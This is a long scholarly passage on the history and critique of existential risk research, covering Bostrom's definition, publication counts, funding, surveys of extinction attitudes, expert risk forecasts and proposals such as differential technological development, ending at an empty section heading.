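Bostrom first presented his paper as a talk in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, he invited comments on the "beefed-up" written version and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. He wrote that existential risks share features that make ordinary risk management unworkable, and that there was a substantial probability of falling victim to one. He focused particularly on destructive uses of nanotechnology.

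In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which he directed until the university closed it in April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. In 2008 he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with sections on dangers from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. The term "global catastrophic risks" could cover the work of people who studied asteroids or epidemics and had no interest in a posthuman future. Other centres followed: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ), and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

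Much of the field's money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, had co-founded one of its first organisations, Giving What We Can, whose members give a significant part of their income to charity. Effective altruists began with global poverty. They compare causes by how neglected, tractable and important they are, and many came to think that the far future scored best, since most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, regards the resources the movement brought as perhaps its most significant contribution. They supported the Oxford institute, helped to found new centres and paid for policy work at think tanks. The history estimates that by 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars,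 and maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists who gave priority to the long-term future.

Two books reached a much larger public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was about the dangers of advanced AI. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compared the range of existential risks and ranked AI highest.

### What the framing changed

Most of the dangers listed in the 2002 paper were not new. Asimov and Leslie had compiled their own lists, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* that some new technologies were so dangerous that humanity should limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that destroys humanity because someone gave it the wrong goal echoed the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom's own contribution was to select dangers by whether humanity could ever recover from them. This test let him put a permanent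 tyranny in the same category as an asteroid impact, which earlier writers had no reason to do because they were cataloguing ways humanity could die out.

The test also changed which disasters seemed to matter most. The Black Death killed more people than almost anything else in recorded history, but it hardly counts when disasters are judged by permanence, because the societies it struck recovered. Bostrom wrote that even the worst of such events were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

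Others were developing similar ideas. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, whose first version dates from September 2000, discusses a hypothetical disaster at a particle collider. It contends that people generally underestimate how bad extinction would be, and recommends more research into unlikely but conceivable catastrophes, including a collapse of the climate or the global ecosystem. The passage may come from a later revision, so it does not prove that the idea was in print before Bostrom's paper, but it suggests that someone else would soon have argued for treating extinction as a special case. Nobody else seems to have been close to including disasters that people survive, as Bostrom did.

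The new framing also turned attention towards technologies that did not yet exist. If no disaster so far has changed humanity's long-term fate, history is a poor guide to where the worst danger lies. According to Beard and Torres, many of the people who first gathered around the concept were transhumanists, and the technologies they needed to enhance humanity could also destroy it. They wanted to know how to develop them safely.

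Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden extinctions, ranked by probability, began with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and ended with runaway global warming. In Ord's 2020 table, nanotechnology has no separate entry, and AI and engineered pandemics are the largest named risks. The concept has remained in use even though the top-ranked danger has changed, which counts in its favour as a general category. The change is also a reason to be cautious about any ranking of technologies that nobody has built.

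### What the publication counts measure

In 2013 Bostrom complained that scholars had neglected the subject. He had searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the comparison in March 2020, as they report in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). More recent searches use the field's own terms.

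| Database and date | Search term | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus, reported in 2013 | human extinction | fewer than 50 |
| | dung beetles | 900 |
| Scopus, March 2020 | human extinction | 100 |
| | dung beetles | 2,103 |
| | genocide | 7,166 |
| Scopus, up to 2024 | existential risk | 455 |
| | global catastrophic risk | 131 |
| OpenAlex, July 2024 | either of these two terms | 3,437 |

Papers on human extinction and papers on dung beetles both at least doubled between the first two searches. Bostrom's search found more than 18 dung beetle papers for each one on extinction, and the later search found 21, so by his own measure, research on extinction had not grown relative to research on dung beetles.

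Schuster and Woods object that the measure is too narrow, because scholars have written a great deal about nuclear war, pandemics and biological weapons without using Bostrom's terms. They found 66,809 results for "human extinction" on JSTOR, a database mainly for the humanities and social sciences, though these probably include many texts that merely contain both words. Still, they are right that Bostrom's comparison is limited, because he counted papers that dealt with extinction under that name, not all the research that might help to prevent it.

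The most thorough count is by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They collected 3,437 documents from OpenAlex, an open catalogue whose search includes full texts where available. They grouped documents with similar reference lists and discarded groups in which "existential risk" had an unrelated meaning, such as a patient's experience of illness. This left about 1,100 documents in ten clusters. The literature grew from around ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although these figures still include some false positives and papers that mention the subject only in passing. AI was the largest topic, closely followed by climate change.

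The field is still small and concentrated in a few countries. Jehn and colleagues attribute about 60% of its publications to authors in the United States and the United Kingdom, and estimate from first names that about three-quarters of all authors are men. Sundaram and Mani (2025) ran the Scopus search up to 2024 for *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review commissioned by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They found that only 1.1% of the publications had an author in Africa.

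The timing of this growth suggests that Bostrom's concept had little effect on academic publishing by itself. Eight years after the 2002 paper, the literature still amounted to about ten documents a year, and rapid growth began at about the time that effective altruism brought in people and money. But many effective altruists chose this cause for reasons that Bostrom had helped to supply, so the effects of his ideas and their money are hard to separate.

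The clusters give some further evidence of direct influence, and it is strongest for research on keeping people fed after a global catastrophe. That cluster appeared in 2015, and Jehn and colleagues say that the field's founding texts directly inspired it. Papers on AI also share many references with those texts, but rapid progress in AI would have worried people anyway. In many other areas, authors raise the concept for discussion but write mainly about something else. Research on nuclear war does not form a cluster despite its long history, perhaps because most people who study it have never needed the new vocabulary.

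### Money and official language

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, put philanthropic funding for institutions that focus on existential risk at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for the Oxford institute, much of it on condition that the institute could hire enough people. Few philosophers direct a budget that large, but the money did little to protect the institute in a dispute with its host university, and the institute closed in 2024.

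Governments have taken up some of the field's language. Cremer and Kemp report that a UN Secretary-General's report on the organisation's future refers to existential risks, and that Boris Johnson cited Ord while British prime minister. In 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planners to assess such risks. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The list plausibly reflects the field's influence, since the field had spent twenty years grouping these dangers together.

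The Act's threshold, however, does not require the harm to be permanent. It covers risks that could destroy critical infrastructure or do "significant harm to human civilization". Sundaram and Mani, writing for the UN office, do keep permanence in their working definition, under which existential risks could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Neither text mentions humanity's potential, and neither would cover a peaceful civilisation whose technology had stopped advancing. Officials have been much readier to consider these dangers together, as Bostrom does, than to adopt his account of what makes them bad.

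Sundaram and Mani say that the Covid-19 pandemic and the war between Russia and Ukraine spurred the growing interest in existential risk in official forums. Researchers had by then developed terms for discussing such risks, and the pandemic gave governments a reason to use them.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves", which differ in how their members define key terms, what they value, how they classify risks and which methods they use. The first wave was transhumanist, followed Bostrom's definition, and studied each danger as a chain of causes that someone might interrupt. The second wave came with effective altruism and had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Its members relied on expected value, put numbers on their beliefs and surveyed experts. Some also began to worry about futures with so much suffering that extinction would be better.

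In the third wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have shifted the emphasis from single hazards to how societies fail, including how vulnerable and exposed they are. They also hold more varied moral views. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, has criticised the field's preference for "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline. Soil erosion, freshwater scarcity and overpopulation are "unsexy" because they build up slowly, involve many disciplines and result from ordinary behaviour. Kuhlemann thinks a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to living people. On this view, an existential catastrophe is not much worse than a slightly smaller one.

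The account comes from participants who take a side in the debate. Both authors place themselves in the third wave, and Torres is one of the field's fiercest critics. Torres once defined an existential risk as an event that would permanently stop us from using the universe's resources to create astronomical amounts of what we value, a definition as ambitious as anything in Bostrom's work. By 2021 Torres had published the essay *Against Longtermism*. The history is therefore partly a record of Torres's own change of mind, written after it happened.

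The boundaries between the waves are also loose. Beard and Torres say that many scholars have moved between waves without noticing any great change in their thinking, and that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. Sundaram and Mani use the same scheme but put Bostrom's early work in the second wave. The publication data only partly support the scheme. Papers on concepts and governance dominated until about 2010, after which the literature spread over many more topics. Each topic's share has stayed fairly similar since then, with somewhat more variety in the last few years. This looks more like steady broadening than a distinct third period.

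### The charge of techno-utopianism

Cremer and Kemp argue that most of the field's best-known work rests on what they call a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that humanity should explore posthuman ways of living, that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and that the long-run future should often decide what we do now. They describe this approach as an ideal type, so an author can fit it without holding every belief in full.

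Cremer and Kemp complain first that few people share this outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. A 2007 survey of the main transhumanist association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. They admit that being unrepresentative does not make a view false, but they worry about a small group with rich backers advising on risks that everyone would bear.

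A second complaint concerns definitions that sound neutral. Ord speaks of destroying humanity's "long-term potential" and proposes that humanity work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection", after making itself safe. But nobody can identify threats to that potential without some idea of what it contains. Cremer and Kemp think techno-utopian values supply that idea unnoticed. They prefer Bostrom's open transhumanism because readers can at least see it and disagree.

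They also doubt that anyone can separate existential from merely catastrophic risks. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, so claims about which disasters would change the next million years seem hopeless. Researchers who search for a single hazard that could kill everybody will favour dangers like AI, where few facts limit speculation, over climate change, for which there is far more evidence. If the values behind the work are wrong, the remedies may do harm. One example is the worldwide surveillance Bostrom has discussed as a defence against very destructive technologies.

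The best reply to the first complaint is that a person can reject all three of the techno-utopian beliefs and still have good reason to study how humanity might end. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody would want some futures, and that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. Beard and Torres, who do not defend the techno-utopians, go further. They say every mainstream ethical theory seems to treat causing or allowing extinction as a profound wrong, though most give it less weight than utilitarians do. Bostrom himself offered reasons that do not depend on adding up lives. However, this reply does not support the idea that a comfortable technological plateau would be a catastrophe.

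Cremer and Kemp's doubt about the boundary between catastrophic and existential risk is weaker than it seems. If nobody knows whether civilisation would recover from a great disaster, there is some chance that the loss would be permanent, and that chance belongs in the estimate of existential risk. This is a reason to take large catastrophes more seriously, but not to stop asking which losses are permanent. In practice Cremer and Kemp want much the same thing, since they would have researchers ask how much an event adds to the likelihood of extinction instead of whether it "is" an existential risk.

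Cremer and Kemp's most useful proposal is to separate studying how likely a catastrophe is from studying how bad it would be. A volcanologist and a transhumanist could then agree on the chance that an eruption destroys the world's harvests, even if they disagree about what would be lost. The separation cannot be complete, because someone must still decide which lasting dictatorships or failed recoveries are bad enough to include. Cremer and Kemp want wider public deliberation to settle such questions. That would make the choice of values fairer and more visible, but people may still disagree after deliberating.

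### The charge that the definition sidelines genocide

Schuster and Woods start from Bostrom's six-cell grid of 2002, which uses genocide as the example of a local, terminal risk. They find it callous to use the destruction of whole peoples to illustrate what an existential risk is *not*. They are equally critical of his population graph, on which the Holocaust is barely visible. In their view, the graph makes a disputed choice about what to count look like a fact confirmed by data. They accept that Bostrom does not deny the victims' suffering.

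Schuster and Woods's deeper argument is that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition, because people who commit it try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth. They draw on Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. They ask why permanently narrowing what humanity can be does not count as curtailing its potential.

They add that scholars of existential risk have ignored a large body of work on how genocides happen and how to prevent them. They quote the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Calling the danger since 1945 unprecedented overlooks what these peoples have already been through.

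The strongest answer is that the grid does not rank events by wickedness. It puts genocide in the same column as human extinction and separates the two only by scope. The definition also covers a genocidal regime that rules the world and can never fall, so anything that makes such a regime more likely is part of the risk.

This answers the charge against the definition, but the definition has always come with the maxipok rule, and a donor who follows it will have less to give to preventing the next genocide. A population graph also doesn't record the loss of a language or a way of life. Anyone who values the human project partly for its many cultural traditions, as Robert Adams does, should see the destruction of a people as a permanent loss to humanity, even if it falls short of the "drastic" loss that Bostrom requires. Where to draw that line is a moral decision, and Schuster and Woods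 are right that it can't be read off a graph.

Schuster and Woods's complaint about neglected scholarship is harder to answer. They found no evidence that Bostrom, or almost anyone else in the field, had consulted writing about societal collapse by peoples who have lived through it. Researchers could learn a good deal from those peoples about how societies survive.

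## What surveys and experiments show

Most people outside the field agree that human extinction would be bad, but few see it as different in kind from a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. Parfit had guessed this when he compared peace with two nuclear wars. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his guess on about 2,300 members of the public and students, then on a small group of people who had made existential risk their main cause.

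### How bad people think extinction is

The researchers described three outcomes to participants: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last, as most did, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

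Some participants read an altered version. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the disaster made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers expected both changes to draw attention away from immediate suffering. In a third version, they asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. In the last, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

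| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term future stressed | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future promised | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every change raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterilisation in the American sample was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the researchers' explanation that people think about the victims and overlook the lost future. People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which may mean that careful thought leads people to that view.

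Still, the reminder about the future failed to persuade half of the British participants and most of the Americans. The researchers persuaded large majorities only by promising a utopia, which nobody can promise in real life. That version guaranteed recovery, described a wonderful future, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the result can't show how much each of these mattered. Some participants may also have taken the instruction to remember the long term as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

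The public's default answer may reflect a less optimistic view of the future as well as a failure to think about it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction was. The argument from future lives therefore appeals to something people already care about, but it also depends on an optimistic forecast that they may not accept.

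No independent team appears to have repeated the three-outcome question. In the main later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and China how much priority extinction deserves. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

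People ranked extinction low even though they thought it could happen. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though the two samples did not differ significantly. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be the top priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. Multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake would give a much lower threshold.

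Two experiments tried to change these judgements. In one, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This cut their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over ordinary social problems than the control group did. In the other, participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, and most passed its practice exercises. The course lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, but changed neither their threshold nor their priorities. Perhaps they couldn't apply the method to extinction, or perhaps they thought that people suffering now should come first, a preference the study did not examine closely.

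People also find it hard to divide money among several existential risks. Humanity must survive all of them, so if they are independent, its overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one danger and a 90% chance of surviving another, which gives it a 45% chance overall. Raising the first chance by ten percentage points brings the total to 54%, but raising the second by ten brings it only to 50%. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), which reports experiments with 2,072 participants, found that people spent too little on the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

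### How likely experts think it is

Bostrom published his first estimate of the probability of existential disaster in 2002. His "subjective opinion" was that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not specify a time period. He added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake.

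Six years later, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. The largest named causes were superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, at 5% each, followed by wars of all kinds at 4% and engineered pandemics at 2%. The estimate for natural pandemics was 0.05%. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century "fairly typical" among those who had examined the matter. In his 2020 book, Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, including a one in ten risk from AI.

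A more systematic attempt began in 2022 with a tournament of 80 experts on particular risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants explained their forecasts and earned money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

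The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-range questions, where events would not soon prove them wrong. People very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

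The newest figures come from a different panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimate rises to 10%, and the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause is 15%.

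| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | No limit | At least 25% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity, if AI progress is rapid | By 2100 | 15% |

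The rows describe different events, so the falling numbers are not evidence that experts have grown calmer. Existential catastrophe includes permanent ruin without extinction, so a person could consistently accept both Ord's 17% for existential catastrophe and the tournament experts' 6% for extinction. Surveys of AI researchers also mix outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used three wordings, all of which combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only one wording included a time limit, which was 100 years.

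### How the short-range forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given four such AI results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

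Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

These results give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. They don't show that the worried experts are right, since AI can advance quickly without killing everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so short-range accuracy is not yet a reliable guide to whose extinction estimates to believe.

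### Why such numbers are weak

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it. If humanity reaches 2100, people who put the risk of extinction by then at 1% will score slightly better than those who said 6%. That will be only weak evidence that 1% was the better estimate, because both groups thought survival was far more likely.

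The samples are also self-selected. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. The 2008 results left out blank answers, though Sandberg and Bostrom warned that some of these might have meant zero. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed through months of debate may not be typical of experts in general.

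The format of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Experts who already had a considered view probably changed less, but the tournament did not test how much less.

The estimates also don't settle which danger to tackle first. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal, since a nuclear war seems at least as likely as a pandemic to leave survivors who never recover. Participants who gave high estimates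 for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the facts about each risk.

For these reasons I would not base any decision on the difference between 6% and 19%. The surveys support the more modest conclusion that many people who have studied the question, including some with good forecasting records, think the risk is too large to ignore.

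### When the calculation may be wrong

For some dangers, scientists can calculate a probability instead of asking for opinions, and the answer is often tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for Bostrom's point that the analysis itself may be mistaken. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

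A published analysis supplies only P(X given A). The second half of the formula is the risk that a flaw could add.

Their test case is particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%. Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken argument left a one in 100,000 annual chance of disaster. The flaw would then add

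0.003 × 0.00001 = 0.00000003

or three in a hundred million, which is 15 times the published limit.

Error rates like this are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing collider disasters, which is more confidence than any chain of human reasoning can justify by itself.

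After the collider had run for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a flaw in the Brookhaven safety argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only people on surviving planets can make such an argument. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

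The hardest number to estimate in Ord and colleagues' formula is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which has to be a matter of judgement. They applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, but a physicist could reply that 0.15% is very high for a disaster that requires several speculative theories to be true at once.

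Independent arguments reduce the problem, since all of them would have to fail together. One safety study for the Geneva collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once, and that if they did not, such black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The formula also does not forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so as dropping it.

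Allowing for mistakes raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, because the true figure can hardly be much lower. But a survey median of 6% could as easily be too high as too low.

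## What would make civilisation more robust

Bostrom ended his 2002 paper with a short list of policies, and many later proposals develop one of them. People have since disagreed mainly about how to divide effort between addressing particular dangers and strengthening civilisation against shocks of any kind. The choice matters because experts differ widely about which danger is greatest.

### Bostrom's list

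Bostrom wanted more research on existential risks, and more public awareness so that people could debate what to do about them. He also called for an international framework to share the costs, because a safer world benefits even countries that paid nothing towards it, which tempts each government to leave the expense to others. A ban on a self-replicating weapon would also achieve little if most countries joined but one built the weapon anyway. Bostrom doubted that the others could always bribe the last few countries to sign, because holdouts can bargain over their price.

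The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) later recommended international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics worse than any natural disease, since existing plans dealt mostly with modest outbreaks in single countries. It also worried that the lack of international norms for climate engineering research was holding back safe work.

Bostrom's most contentious proposal was to stay ready to use force pre-emptively as a last resort. In his example, a laboratory has built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive self-replicating robots are on the internet, a defence against them is much harder to build than the robots, and other laboratories will soon catch up. Most countries accept monitoring and temporary limits on the machines, but a few refuse. Bostrom would try persuasion first, then threats, and finally force, using no more than necessary and perhaps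 compensating the people of the country attacked. He thought democracies should discuss such cases in advance, because the first clear demonstration of the danger might be the catastrophe itself.

The conclusion is hard to reject if we accept every fact in the story, but a real government would have to act on estimates, and expert estimates of existential risk vary enormously. A government that wanted to attack a rival for other reasons could pick an estimate that justified the attack. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could also itself cause a global catastrophe.

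The measures Bostrom suggested against individual risks are much less controversial. Governments could spend more on asteroid surveys and appoint a watchdog to commission independent reviews of hazardous physics experiments, instead of relying on scientists who have a stake in going ahead. Disease monitoring, drug stockpiles and quarantine drills would help against both an extinction-level pandemic and an ordinary epidemic. Bostrom thought these would probably be worth their cost even if existential risk were ignored.

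### Differential technological development

Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies. A little illegal production of ozone-depleting chemicals does limited harm, but a single release of a self-replicating robot could be fatal. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, people may be able to influence the order, so that vaccines, sensors and protective equipment come before the weapons they defend against.

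In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restate the idea as a principle for governments and others who fund or regulate research. They point out that the world already follows it in one area, by favouring low-emission technologies. A technology can reduce risk by making another one less dangerous or by replacing it with a safer alternative, as a wind farm replaces a coal plant.

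Choosing the order in which to develop dangerous technologies can be difficult. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, and before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. A superintelligence could also speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

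The argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on how much hurrying would add to the risk. To take invented numbers, suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction whether it comes first or second, and nanotechnology carries a 5% risk if it comes first but only 1% if a superintelligence is there to help. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% with superintelligence first, and 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% with nanotechnology first. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 15%, the first figure falls to 0.85 × 0.99 = 84.2%, and nanotechnology should come first.

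It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom recommended surveillance because it makes rules easier to enforce, but it would also help to maintain the kind of permanent tyranny that he counts as an existential catastrophe. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, add that AI-enhanced surveillance could weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing hidden weapons.

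### Preparing for the unforeseen

Bostrom's list of possible sudden extinctions included a category for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Measures against particular risks do not help with these. In *Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, Jebari (2015) proposed borrowing methods from safety engineering, because engineers have long had to protect against failures they cannot predict. Complex systems such as nuclear power stations typically fail because of unforeseen circumstances, gaps in theory, unexpectedly heavy loads or human error. Calculations based on known failures miss many of these causes, so engineers give up some performance to protect against their own mistaken assumptions.

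One method engineers use is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, they may limit it to 50 tons, or even 10. The margin helps whatever the cause of the weakness. Jebari thinks humanity's large population, spread over most of the Earth's land, has a similar effect. Diversity may also have this effect, though it is often expensive. Farmers prefer animals that grow fast, which makes herds more alike and lets one unknown disease kill more animals. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of diversity will matter. A population with varied immune systems would be better protected against a pandemic, but perhaps not against anything else.

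Another method is to build several barriers, each capable of stopping a failure by itself. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls, defenders with boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out. Jebari stresses that the barriers should be independent and as different as possible, so that whatever breaks one does not also break the next. He recommends permanently occupied underground refuges as a barrier for humanity.

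Other general measures include disaster warning systems, backup communications, stores of food and technical knowledge, and compulsory insurance for dangerous activities. Prediction contests might reveal growing risks, but nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, so the organisers would have to ask about smaller disasters and warning signs.

Some researchers think resilience should replace risk analysis when a threat is very uncertain, just as a household can store food and water without knowing which emergency will come. Baum (2018) disagrees in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, arguing that even a rough judgement that a measure reduces harm is a kind of risk analysis, and that a focus on resilience could lead people to neglect good opportunities for prevention. Sepasspour (2023), in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues for general measures because they are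 efficient. Emergency planners already prepare for several kinds of disaster together because many require the same response. Sepasspour recommends that governments do this for global catastrophes, and also consider those risks in ordinary policy on health, infrastructure, trade and defence.

The main objection to general measures is that asteroids, engineered viruses and AI have very little in common. A telescope that finds asteroids can't detect a virus, and a rule for virus laboratories does nothing to control AI. Many of the most effective measures will therefore be specific to one danger. The objection is strong for prevention but weaker for recovery, since the same food stores could help after an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. However, some dangers might leave nobody to recover. General measures are therefore valuable alongside work on specific risks, but they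 are a poor substitute for it.

### How a danger gets past three layers of defence

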